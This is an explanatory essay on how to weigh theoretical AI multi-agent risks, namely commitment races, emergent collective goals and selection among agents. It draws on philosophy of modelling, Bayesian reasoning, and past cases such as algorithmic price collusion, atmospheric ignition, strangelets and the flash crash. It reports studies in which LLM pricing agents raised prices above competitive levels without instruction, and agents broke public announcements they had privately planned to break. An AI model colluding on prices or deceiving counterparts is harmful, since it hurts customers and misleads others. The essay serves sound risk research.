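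Akerlof's proof that a used-car market can collapse contains no mistake, but people buy used cars every day. Real markets have features that his model leaves out, such as guarantees and brand names. The 47% crash rate in the game of Chicken likewise follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast for AI agents.

Sugden describes three ways of reasoning from a model in which a cause produces an effect. If we observe both the cause and the effect in the world, we can infer that the cause explains the effect. If we observe only the effect, we can infer that the cause is probably at work. If we observe only the cause, we can predict the effect. Only prediction is possible for a harm that has never occurred, so we cannot support the argument by showing that the model's outcome matches a real one.

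Even a model that is too unrealistic for prediction can show that something is possible. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen without giving evidence that it did or will happen that way. It is most useful against a claim that something is impossible. For example, a single counterexample in a model is enough to refute the belief that rationality alone would stop two agents from ruining each other, or the belief that agents loyal to their principals could never leave all those principals worse off.

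Sugden thinks a good model can do more than this. He thinks of models as descriptions of imaginary worlds that could be real, and compares them to realistic novels, whose characters never lived but behave as such people would. Someone who sees racially segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland too, because similar causes probably operate there. Sugden argues that people can reason from an imaginary city about real cities in the same way, and with more confidence the more credible the imaginary one is.

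A credible model's assumptions are consistent with each other and with what people know about causes in the real world. By this standard, the Chicken model suits some AI agents better than others. It assumes that the drivers understand the game perfectly but cannot agree on who should swerve. That is believable for two agents from rival companies that meet once, but much less so for agents that trade with each other every day and could settle on a convention.

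A model's credibility is still a poor guide to how often its outcomes occur. Biologists study contests between animals with the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken. Mathematically, animals can avoid fights over territory if intruders give way to owners or if owners give way to intruders. In a 2009 article, Sugden notes that the biologist John Maynard Smith knew of only a few apparent cases of "paradoxical" conventions, such as owners giving way. Maynard Smith took their rarity as a sign that such equilibria are possible but unlikely, which the proof alone could not have shown.

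### When different models agree

Researchers often try to make up for unrealistic assumptions by checking whether different models lead to the same result. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins defended this practice, called robustness analysis, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey animal is r × b ÷ m. Here r is the prey's natural growth rate, m is the predators' natural death rate, and b is the rate at which predators convert captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If it halves r and doubles m, the ratio falls to a quarter of its old value, so prey become more common relative to predators.

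This result, the Volterra principle, still holds when modellers add a limit on the number of prey or on how much each predator can eat. The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles for ever, but these cycles disappear once modellers limit the number of prey.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models guarantees a true conclusion only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, the agreement may reflect a shared mistake. Levins himself required the models to have "a common biological assumption" (quoted in Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, 2023), and varying the other assumptions does not test that one.

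Weisberg accepts that agreement among models does not confirm their conclusion. He argues that it identifies a more modest claim: other things being equal, any system with the structure the models share will behave as they predict. Confidence in that claim comes from past success in using the same mathematics to represent similar systems. To apply the claim to a real case, researchers still have to show that the system has this structure and that nothing else overrides its effect.

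In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that existing accounts treat logical truths as if they were evidence. An ideal reasoner would already know everything that follows from a model's assumptions, and so would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real researchers do not know in advance which assumptions a result depends on. Finding that they can drop one gives them reason to be more confident that the core assumptions the models share produce the result. But Lehtinen regards this as non-empirical support, which has to be combined with evidence about the core assumptions before it can support conclusions about the world.

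The bargaining models behind the commitment race vary more in their results than the predator models do. Some end in conflict, some in delay and some in immediate agreement. The worst outcomes arise when the parties commit themselves before they know what the others have done and cannot quickly reverse the commitment. Comparing the models therefore helps identify which features of real AI agents matter most. But these models all assume that each party chooses whatever serves it best. If AI agents choose differently, for example by imitating human bargainers in their training data, the models could all be wrong.

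### What makes an analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains terms for assessing arguments by analogy that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the familiar case and the new one, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one.

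In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. The planets shared many features with the Earth, but nobody knew whether these features had much to do with life.

An argument from analogy therefore needs more than a large number of similarities. Hesse required a causal connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two similar conditions. The familiar case must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. For Bartha, the connection is often causal, but it can also be something else, such as a mathematical proof.

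Each of the three AI risks relies on an analogy that these terms help to assess.

| Familiar case | Positive analogy | Negative analogy | Neutral analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken between people | Each side gains if the other yields, and both suffer if neither does | Some AI agents could read each other's code | Whether agents will rush to commit before they learn about each other |
| Termite colonies | Many members act on local information without a central plan | Most groups of AI agents have no evolutionary history as groups | Whether a group will keep pursuing an outcome after new members take over |
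| Biological evolution | Agents vary, copies resemble their originals, and some agents leave more copies | Developers can redesign agents and foresee some of the effects | Whether harmful traits lead to more copies |

In Chicken, once one player makes a visible and irrevocable commitment, the other player's best option is to yield. This reasoning applies only to AI agents that weigh consequences and can bind themselves, so the strength of the analogy depends on which agents it describes.

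Bartha requires some reason to think that the connection seen in the known case could also hold in the new one. In termites, that connection comes from evolution, which shaped the insects' responses until together they produced a mound. Most groups of AI agents have no such history, so there is less reason to think the same connection could hold for them.

Evolution provides the strongest connection of the three, because the Price equation holds for software as well as for organisms. But the equation does not determine which traits lead to more copies.

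Charles Darwin reasoned in the opposite direction from Hendrycks, using the breeding of domestic animals as an analogy for selection in the wild. He thought that this and other background knowledge made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough for him to take the hypothesis seriously and see how many facts it could explain. Similarly, the analogies with termites and evolution are better for showing that a risk deserves investigation than for estimating its probability.

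### Can an experiment stand in for something out of reach?

Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes emit radiation, but the radiation from known black holes would be far too faint to detect. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thebault, 2016) describes a workaround that William Unruh proposed in 1981. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot escape from the fast region, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Unruh argued that this "dumb hole" should emit a counterpart of Hawking's radiation. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this counterpart in a cloud of ultracold atoms.

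Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments like this could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their argument relies on theoretical arguments that the radiation does not depend on what a system is made of. If those are right, the radiation should appear in many kinds of laboratory system, and finding it there would be evidence about black holes.

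The philosophers Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply that this reasoning is circular. A fluid experiment is evidence about black holes only if the theory behind the comparison describes black holes correctly, which physicists have been unable to check. According to Quanta Magazine (2016), many black-hole experts reject the analogy for the same reason. Other philosophers think the experiments provide limited support.

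*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses Bayesian methods, which treat degrees of belief as probabilities, to analyse the problem. It finds that support for Hawking's prediction levels off as successful experiments accumulate, so even a very large number of them would not be conclusive.

Suppose, for example, that there is initially a 20% chance that black holes radiate, and a 40% chance that fluids and black holes behave alike in this respect. If they behave alike, enough successful fluid experiments will show that black holes radiate. If they do not, the experiments are irrelevant and the chance stays at 20%. The overall chance can then rise to 52% (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2), but more experiments of the same kind cannot raise it further. Physicists would first need a reason to increase the 40% figure. Dardashti and colleagues hope to find one in experiments on very different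 systems.

Simulated populations of AI agents raise the same difficulty. In the arithmetic market, careless agents took over when customers paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones. To conclude that careless agents will take over real markets, we have to assume that real customers pay in much the same way. That is the main point in doubt, and running the simulation more times would not resolve it.

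But AI researchers have two advantages over physicists who study black holes. Many of their simulations contain real language models, which are part of the system they want to understand. They can also observe how real customers choose between agents, while nobody can take measurements at a black hole. These advantages are smaller for questions about much more capable agents that don't exist yet.

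### How strongly does a result favour a hypothesis?

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. Multiplying the odds that the hypothesis is true by the ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that commitment races will cause serious harm among real AI agents. A new simulation then produces a crash. Such a result might have a 90% chance if the danger is real, and still a 60% chance if it is not, because researchers tend to choose settings where something interesting happens. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the chance of serious harm rises to about 14%. If the researchers had programmed the agents to crash,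 the result would have been certain in either case, so the chance would have stayed at 10%.

Proofs and analogies are harder to handle in this way because they are not observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether a single statement of evidence can capture what an analogy contributes. One alternative is to use proofs and analogies to help choose the starting probability, known as the prior.

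People may then disagree about the prior for a long time. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, point out that different priors tend to converge when data are abundant, but often don't in frontier research. For example, two people who start at 1% and 30% move to about 3% and 56% after one observation with a likelihood ratio of 3. After ten independent observations of the same strength, both are above 99%. Each AI risk has only a few relevant experiments, so two careful readers can agree about every result and still disagree widely about the danger.

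### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculation of risk can itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard rule of probability to take this into account:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

- X means that the catastrophe occurs, and P(X) is its overall probability.
- A means that the argument is sound, and P(A) is the probability that it is.
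- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure that the argument provides.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw alone contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so the overall risk is about 10,000 times the report's figure.

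A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers with serious flaws are never retracted.

Suppose an argument implies a 90% risk. A 0.1% chance of a flaw in the argument would hardly change that estimate, but arguments about AI agents that do not yet exist are much less secure. If the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is unsound, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 31%. That is about a third of the original estimate, but it is not negligible, even though the argument is probably unsound.

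Ord and colleagues treat an argument as sound if its general theory is adequate, its particular model is adequate, and its calculations are correct. For commitment races, the theory might be that AI agents choose what best serves their goals, and the model might be Chicken with irrevocable commitments. Suppose the theory has a 75% chance of being adequate, the model has a 40% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations are certainly correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 30% chance of soundness in the example.

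This breakdown shows that more research would help if it tested the model's chance, since rechecking the algebra would not change the estimate. If new evidence raised that chance from 40% to 60%, the overall risk would rise from 31% to 43%. If it lowered the chance to 20%, the risk would fall to 18%.

A second argument for the same risk also strengthens the case if it could be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being sound, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them is. The gain is smaller if both depend on the same doubtful assumption, as when two models share a mistake.

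One objection is that such reasoning could make any wild claim look alarming. Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove will not destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is not a reason to dismiss the three AI risks, because each has a mechanism that works at least in models.

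*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how the public should assess risks, argues that the objection does not apply to AI in any case, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It accepts that these figures are often imprecise and contested, and must come from experts' qualitative judgements. The formula applies to those judgements too.

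## How have earlier risks first argued from theory turned out?

Earlier risks based on theory have turned out in different ways. Economists and lawyers warned that pricing algorithms might learn to collude. Petrol stations in Germany later raised their margins much as the argument predicted, although the reason is still in dispute. Physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but calculations provided strong evidence against both fears. Investigators worked out the mechanism of the 2010 flash crash only after it happened.

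### The argument that algorithms would collude

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a week at a high price and €6 a week in a price war, when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns €15 a week until the rival responds. If the rival takes a week to respond, the seller gains €5, and the price war has to last almost nine days to wipe out that gain. If the rival's software responds within an hour, a 75-minute price war is enough. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give this faster response as one reason algorithms might make collusion easier.

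The argument shows that algorithms could sustain high prices, but not that they would learn to. A 2015 model by the economist Bruno Salcedo implied that collusion was inevitable, but it assumed that each algorithm could periodically decode its rivals while they stayed unchanged.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would find such a scheme by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation and updates one entry at a time. Two simulated firms each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had set in the previous round, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. At first the programs chose at random, then they relied more and more on what they had learned. They could not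 communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

The pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues took away the programs' memory, which made retaliation impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also fell from over 80% to 16% of that gap when the programs gave much less weight to future profits. Both results fit the theory. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

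The main weakness was speed, since with typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize. That would take about 590 days if firms changed prices every minute, and over 2,300 years if they changed them daily.

### What happened at German petrol stations

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effects without knowing which stations had bought it. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around the time the software became available.

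Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters might subsidise the software, and that its decision would not depend on conditions at any one station.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should also have gained, so it more likely raised margins by weakening competition.

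The study's estimates changed between versions. In the first, circulated in 2020, Assad and her co-authors estimated an average rise of 9%, and a rise of 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. In the next version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) raised the two-station estimate to 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. Both versions found a rise, but its size is less certain.

The 2021 version also reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would make sense if it needed time to learn. Stations in these markets became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its price increases.

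The harm came after the warning but before the evidence. The petrol data run from 2016 to 2018, so German drivers had probably been paying the higher margins for some time when Calvano and colleagues published their simulations in October 2020.

### Do the simulations explain the real prices?

A simulation and a market can produce similar results for different reasons. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Assad and colleagues also don't know whether competing stations bought the same software. If the stations did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices without any algorithm learning to collude.

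In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's aims. They also point out that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm.

Researchers also disagree about whether the simulated programs colluded at all. Economists call high prices "genuine" collusion if the threat of punishment sustains them, and "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would pay. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can become stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability of this.

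*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices again settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced price cut again led to a price war and a recovery. But a forced price *increase* led to the same price war. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs would have returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from any starting point. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that the programs were punishing a price cut.

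Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible reply to each program's fixed strategy. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect, but a longer plan of deviations raised profits by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing their best reply in only one pair, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported this for about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check covered only single price changes, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best reply, so the disagreement is not fully resolved.

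The clearest test of whether learned collusion transfers was to pair each program with a new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from separate training runs and stopped them from learning further, prices fell to only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse, but their programs kept learning and partly restored their profits over tens of thousands of rounds. So software that a firm trained in private would not collude with rivals' software as soon as it was deployed, although collusion might develop later.

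### Language models that set prices

Language models removed the objection about speed. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and had instructions to maximise long-run profit that did not mention collusion. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each, and prices rose well above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher under the set that repeated the importance of profit than under the set that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

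The agents wrote down plans between rounds, so the researchers could run a test that would be impossible with human managers. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Plans to avoid a price war therefore seem to contribute to high prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time.

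In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Real competitors may use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences affect collusion, mainly with agents running on DeepSeek-R1.

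| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that ordinary variety would protect customers in many markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is less reassuring. Lee had four sellers use the cheapest models from four providers, in every combination of one model, two models or all four. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 24% for all-DeepSeek markets. GPT agents captured none, but only because they priced *above* the monopoly level, which also hurts customers.

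Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than each model's behavior in single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Keppo and colleagues may have found collusion fragile partly because they used DeepSeek, which was much less collusive than Claude or Gemini in Lee's test.

After more than a decade of debate, the prediction that algorithms can raise prices without instructions to collude has strong experimental support. It is less certain why they do so and under what conditions. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market leaves out many complications of real ones, and nobody has yet studied how language models affect prices in a real market, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol-pricing software.

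### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the reaction released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fusion would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in an August 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. By then, four bombs had exploded in the atmosphere, three in 1945 and one in a test in July 1946.

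The analysis compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The physicists made deliberately extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, but losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, so the reaction would have died out. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at temperatures that the bombs of the time could not produce in a large enough volume of air. Another form of energy loss, not included in the ratio, made ignition even less likely.

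Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their caution was reasonable, since generous assumptions about a known reaction don't protect against one that nobody has considered. In 1954, for example, the Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

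### Strangelets and the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged one might attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

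Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Frank Wilczek and Jack Sandweiss reviewed the danger for the laboratory and published their assessment in 2000. They argued that a disaster would require strangelets to be stable, carry a negative charge and survive in collisions hot enough to break them apart, all of which they considered unlikely.

They also cited the Moon's survival after billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at energies comparable to the collider's. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do damage, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. The strength of this evidence therefore depended on assumptions about how strangelets form and survive.

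The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the way these margins were reported. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz had used astronomical evidence to put the probability of disaster below 1 in 50 million. With a world population of six billion, that bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review, about 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected toll.

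These figures are upper limits that the astronomical evidence could place on the risk, not estimates of the risk itself. Kent objected that commentators, including the reviewers at first, had presented these limits as sufficient by themselves. He did not argue that a disaster was likely, and Jaffe and colleagues ultimately relied on their theoretical arguments instead of the limits. Kent argued that the acceptable risk, by comparison with rules on radiation, would be at most about 1 in a million billion per year. A limit this small is credible only if it allows for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. The collider started up in 2000 and no disaster followed.

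### Why physics allowed a bound

In both cases, physicists could assume an extreme value for an unknown quantity and check whether disaster was still ruled out. Even with an exaggerated rate of nitrogen fusion, the air still cooled, so they did not need to know the exact rate. The same physical laws also apply everywhere, so collisions on the Moon are evidence about collisions in New York, and publishing a safety report does not change how nuclei behave.

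Game theory rarely offers a reassuring worst case of this kind. In the game of Chicken with commitments, the crash rate is zero in some equilibria and 47% in another, even though the scores are the same. If each driver wrongly expects the other to yield, they crash every time, so extreme assumptions about beliefs cannot rule out disaster. Evidence also transfers less well, because different agents may play the same game differently and may change their strategies when the rules change.

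Designers can sometimes cap losses even when theory provides no upper bound. If an agent can spend no more than €1,000, its direct losses can't exceed that amount, whatever it believes about its rivals. But a spending limit doesn't cover other kinds of loss, and many agents that each stay within their limits can still do great harm together.

### The flash crash, explained afterwards

The fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010 was a harm of this kind. According to a report US regulators published that September, a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

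High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. During one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

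The general danger was already known, because a US presidential task force had partly blamed the crash of 1987 on programs that sold automatically as prices fell. But investigators needed months with trading records to reconstruct the particular loop of 2010, and the explanation kept changing. In 2015, prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 crash with large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. Ordinary behaviour may therefore have contributed, which makes such a crash hard to foresee by looking for a faulty program.

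### What made some of these risks testable

Collusion was the easiest of these risks to test because researchers could study many small instances. They could simulate cartels without harming anyone, and a real cartel between two petrol stations costs drivers a few cents a litre. The other cases shared some of these advantages.

| Risk | Small or harmless instances | Measurable outcome | Comparison |
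|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic collusion | Simulated sellers, local petrol markets | Profits and margins | Programs without memory, stations without competitors |
| Atmospheric ignition | None of the spreading fire itself | Ratio of energy lost to energy gained | None |
| Strangelets | Natural cosmic-ray collisions | Survival of the Moon and stars | None |
| Flash crash | Few that anyone had studied beforehand | Prices and trades, second by second | The three previous days |

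The comparison group was the most useful for separating possible causes. Without data on stations that had no competitors, Assad and colleagues could not have distinguished weaker competition from better demand forecasts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price increase also helped separate causes, by showing that the supposed punishment did not depend on an offence.

Even with all three advantages, researchers established the outcome more easily than the mechanism. Prevention depends on the mechanism. Breaking up familiar pairs of algorithms might work if their high prices depend on a shared history, but it would do little if a common supplier coordinates the algorithms.

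### Why these cases give no success rate

These three cases, one warning that came true and two that did not, don't show how often theory is right, because people remember them for being dramatic or well documented, and most failed warnings leave little trace. Suppose theorists made 100 warnings, of which 10 came true, and people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 false alarms. Among the remembered warnings, 47% came true, although the real rate was 10%.

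Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. A warning that leads people to prevent a harm can later look like a false alarm. If a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to record it, so any surviving list of such fears can include only those that did not come true. Some cases have no clear outcome, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, which never launched a retaliatory strike but might have done so after a false warning.

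To estimate a real success rate, researchers would need to record warnings as people make them, state in advance what would count as success, and follow every warning for a fixed period. Even then, a rate for warnings about prices and particle physics might not apply to warnings about AI agents.

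## What observations could count for or against these risks before they occur?

An observation is strong evidence about a risk only if it is much more likely when the risk is real than when it is not. Many demonstrations do not meet this standard, but researchers could already run better tests for parts of all three risks. They could check whether agents bind themselves before learning about each other, whether a group restores an outcome after its members change, and whether people copy harmful agents more often than harmless ones. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, especially about rare disasters.

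### Weak and strong tests

Suppose a demonstration has a 60% chance of producing the feared behaviour if the risk is real and a 40% chance if it is not. Seeing the behaviour then raises an initial 10% estimate that the risk is real to only 14%. If the chances were 60% and 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 12 instead of 1.5, and the estimate would rise to 57%.

The stronger test also changes the estimate more when the behaviour does not appear, lowering it from 10% to 4.5%, while the weaker test lowers it only to 7%.

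Many demonstrations are weak tests because researchers choose instructions and payoffs that give the behaviour a good chance of appearing. Even a strong test becomes weak if researchers run many versions and report only the most striking result. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a 5% chance of producing the behaviour even if the risk is not real. The chance that at least one version produces it is then 64%. If the risk is real, at least one almost certainly will, so the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to about 1.6. Vaid's experiments on cheating limited this problem because their designs and predictions were fixed in advance.

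### Do agents commit before they look?

In the 1990s, economists designed a game suitable for testing commitment races. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, paired people to play rival firms, each choosing how much to produce. A player could fix a quantity in the first period without knowing what the other would do, or wait until the second period and see any quantity the other had already fixed.

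If one player committed to 12 units, the other's best reply was 6, which earned the leader 72 and the follower 36. If both waited, theory predicted that each would earn 64. If both committed to 12, neither earned anything. The game therefore resembles Chicken with commitments.

The outcome that theory predicted, in which one player leads and the other follows, was extremely rare. Players committed early in 61% of 890 choices, and only about a tenth of those commitments were to 12 units. In the symmetric equilibrium that Huck and colleagues calculated, players commit 40% of the time, always to 10 units. Players therefore committed more often than this equilibrium predicts, but less aggressively on average. They also became milder with practice, as the share of commitments that were to 6 or 7 units rose from 10% in the first half of the experiment to 24% in the second. Players who had waited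 often punished a large commitment by producing more than was profitable for themselves.

Other experiments have contradicted theories of timing. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Mueller and Normann, 2005), players made a binding choice of when to produce before they chose how much. Theory predicted that both would choose the first period, but a substantial proportion chose the second. *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* notes that several experiments failed to find the predicted leaders and followers. It would be risky to assume, without testing them, that AI agents follow the theory more closely.

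In a version for AI agents, software would enforce the commitments and each agent would decide when to make one. Early commitment alone would be weak evidence of a race, because language models sometimes settle on a choice too soon for other reasons. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose one of two peers to do a task in each of 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. They gained nothing by settling early, so the cause was poor exploration.

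Researchers could distinguish racing from mere haste by varying whether rivals can see an agent's commitment. A commitment hidden until the end cannot make a rival yield, so a racing agent has less reason to hurry. If agents commit just as early when their commitments are hidden, they are probably not racing. Their commitments might still clash, but teaching the agents to explore would then be a better remedy than changing the rules on commitment.

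A sharper test would offer each agent free information about its rival's plans. An agent normally has no reason to refuse free information, but in a commitment race it may, because a rival that knows the agent has looked can expect it to give way. If agents read the plans in secret but refused to read them when the rival would know, that would support the theory, since few other explanations would fit. If agents always read the plans before committing, or made moderate, compatible demands, that would be evidence against it.

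Researchers could also record what the agents intend. *When Agents Lie* had agents write a private plan before making a public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, when agents broke an announcement, their private plan already included doing so over 90% of the time. The same method could show whether an agent commits early to limit its rival's options, although a written plan may not reveal everything that influenced the agent's decision.

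Existing tests leave out important parts of this design. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* does not test promises that agents choose for themselves, leaving them to future work. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) identifies a gap in tests of step-by-step negotiation between several parties under binding commitments. In one of the closest earlier designs it describes, a commitment binds only if the parties accept it together, so no agent can bind itself alone.

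The trend across generations of models matters as much as any single result. It would count against the risk if newer models clashed less often than older ones under the same rules, and in favour if they committed earlier and clashed more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently act selfishly in one-off social dilemmas, and it cites earlier reports that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. These findings are a bad sign but only indirect evidence, because a more capable model could be more selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfishness is always the better choice for each player, but more cautious in Chicken, where mutual aggression is disastrous.

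The tests should also pair models from different companies. *When Agents Lie* found that some models treat announcements as binding and others treat them as non-binding. The resulting differences in score appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An experiment that pairs a model only with copies of itself would miss this kind of misunderstanding.

### Does a group restore an outcome that no member was told to pursue?

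Researchers could look for a termite-like collective goal by disturbing an outcome the group maintains and replacing the group's members. Suppose ten agents handle separate requests for a software company and together keep an old database running, though nobody instructed them to. Researchers could delete the database, erase the agents' notes and bring in ten new agents with the same individual jobs.

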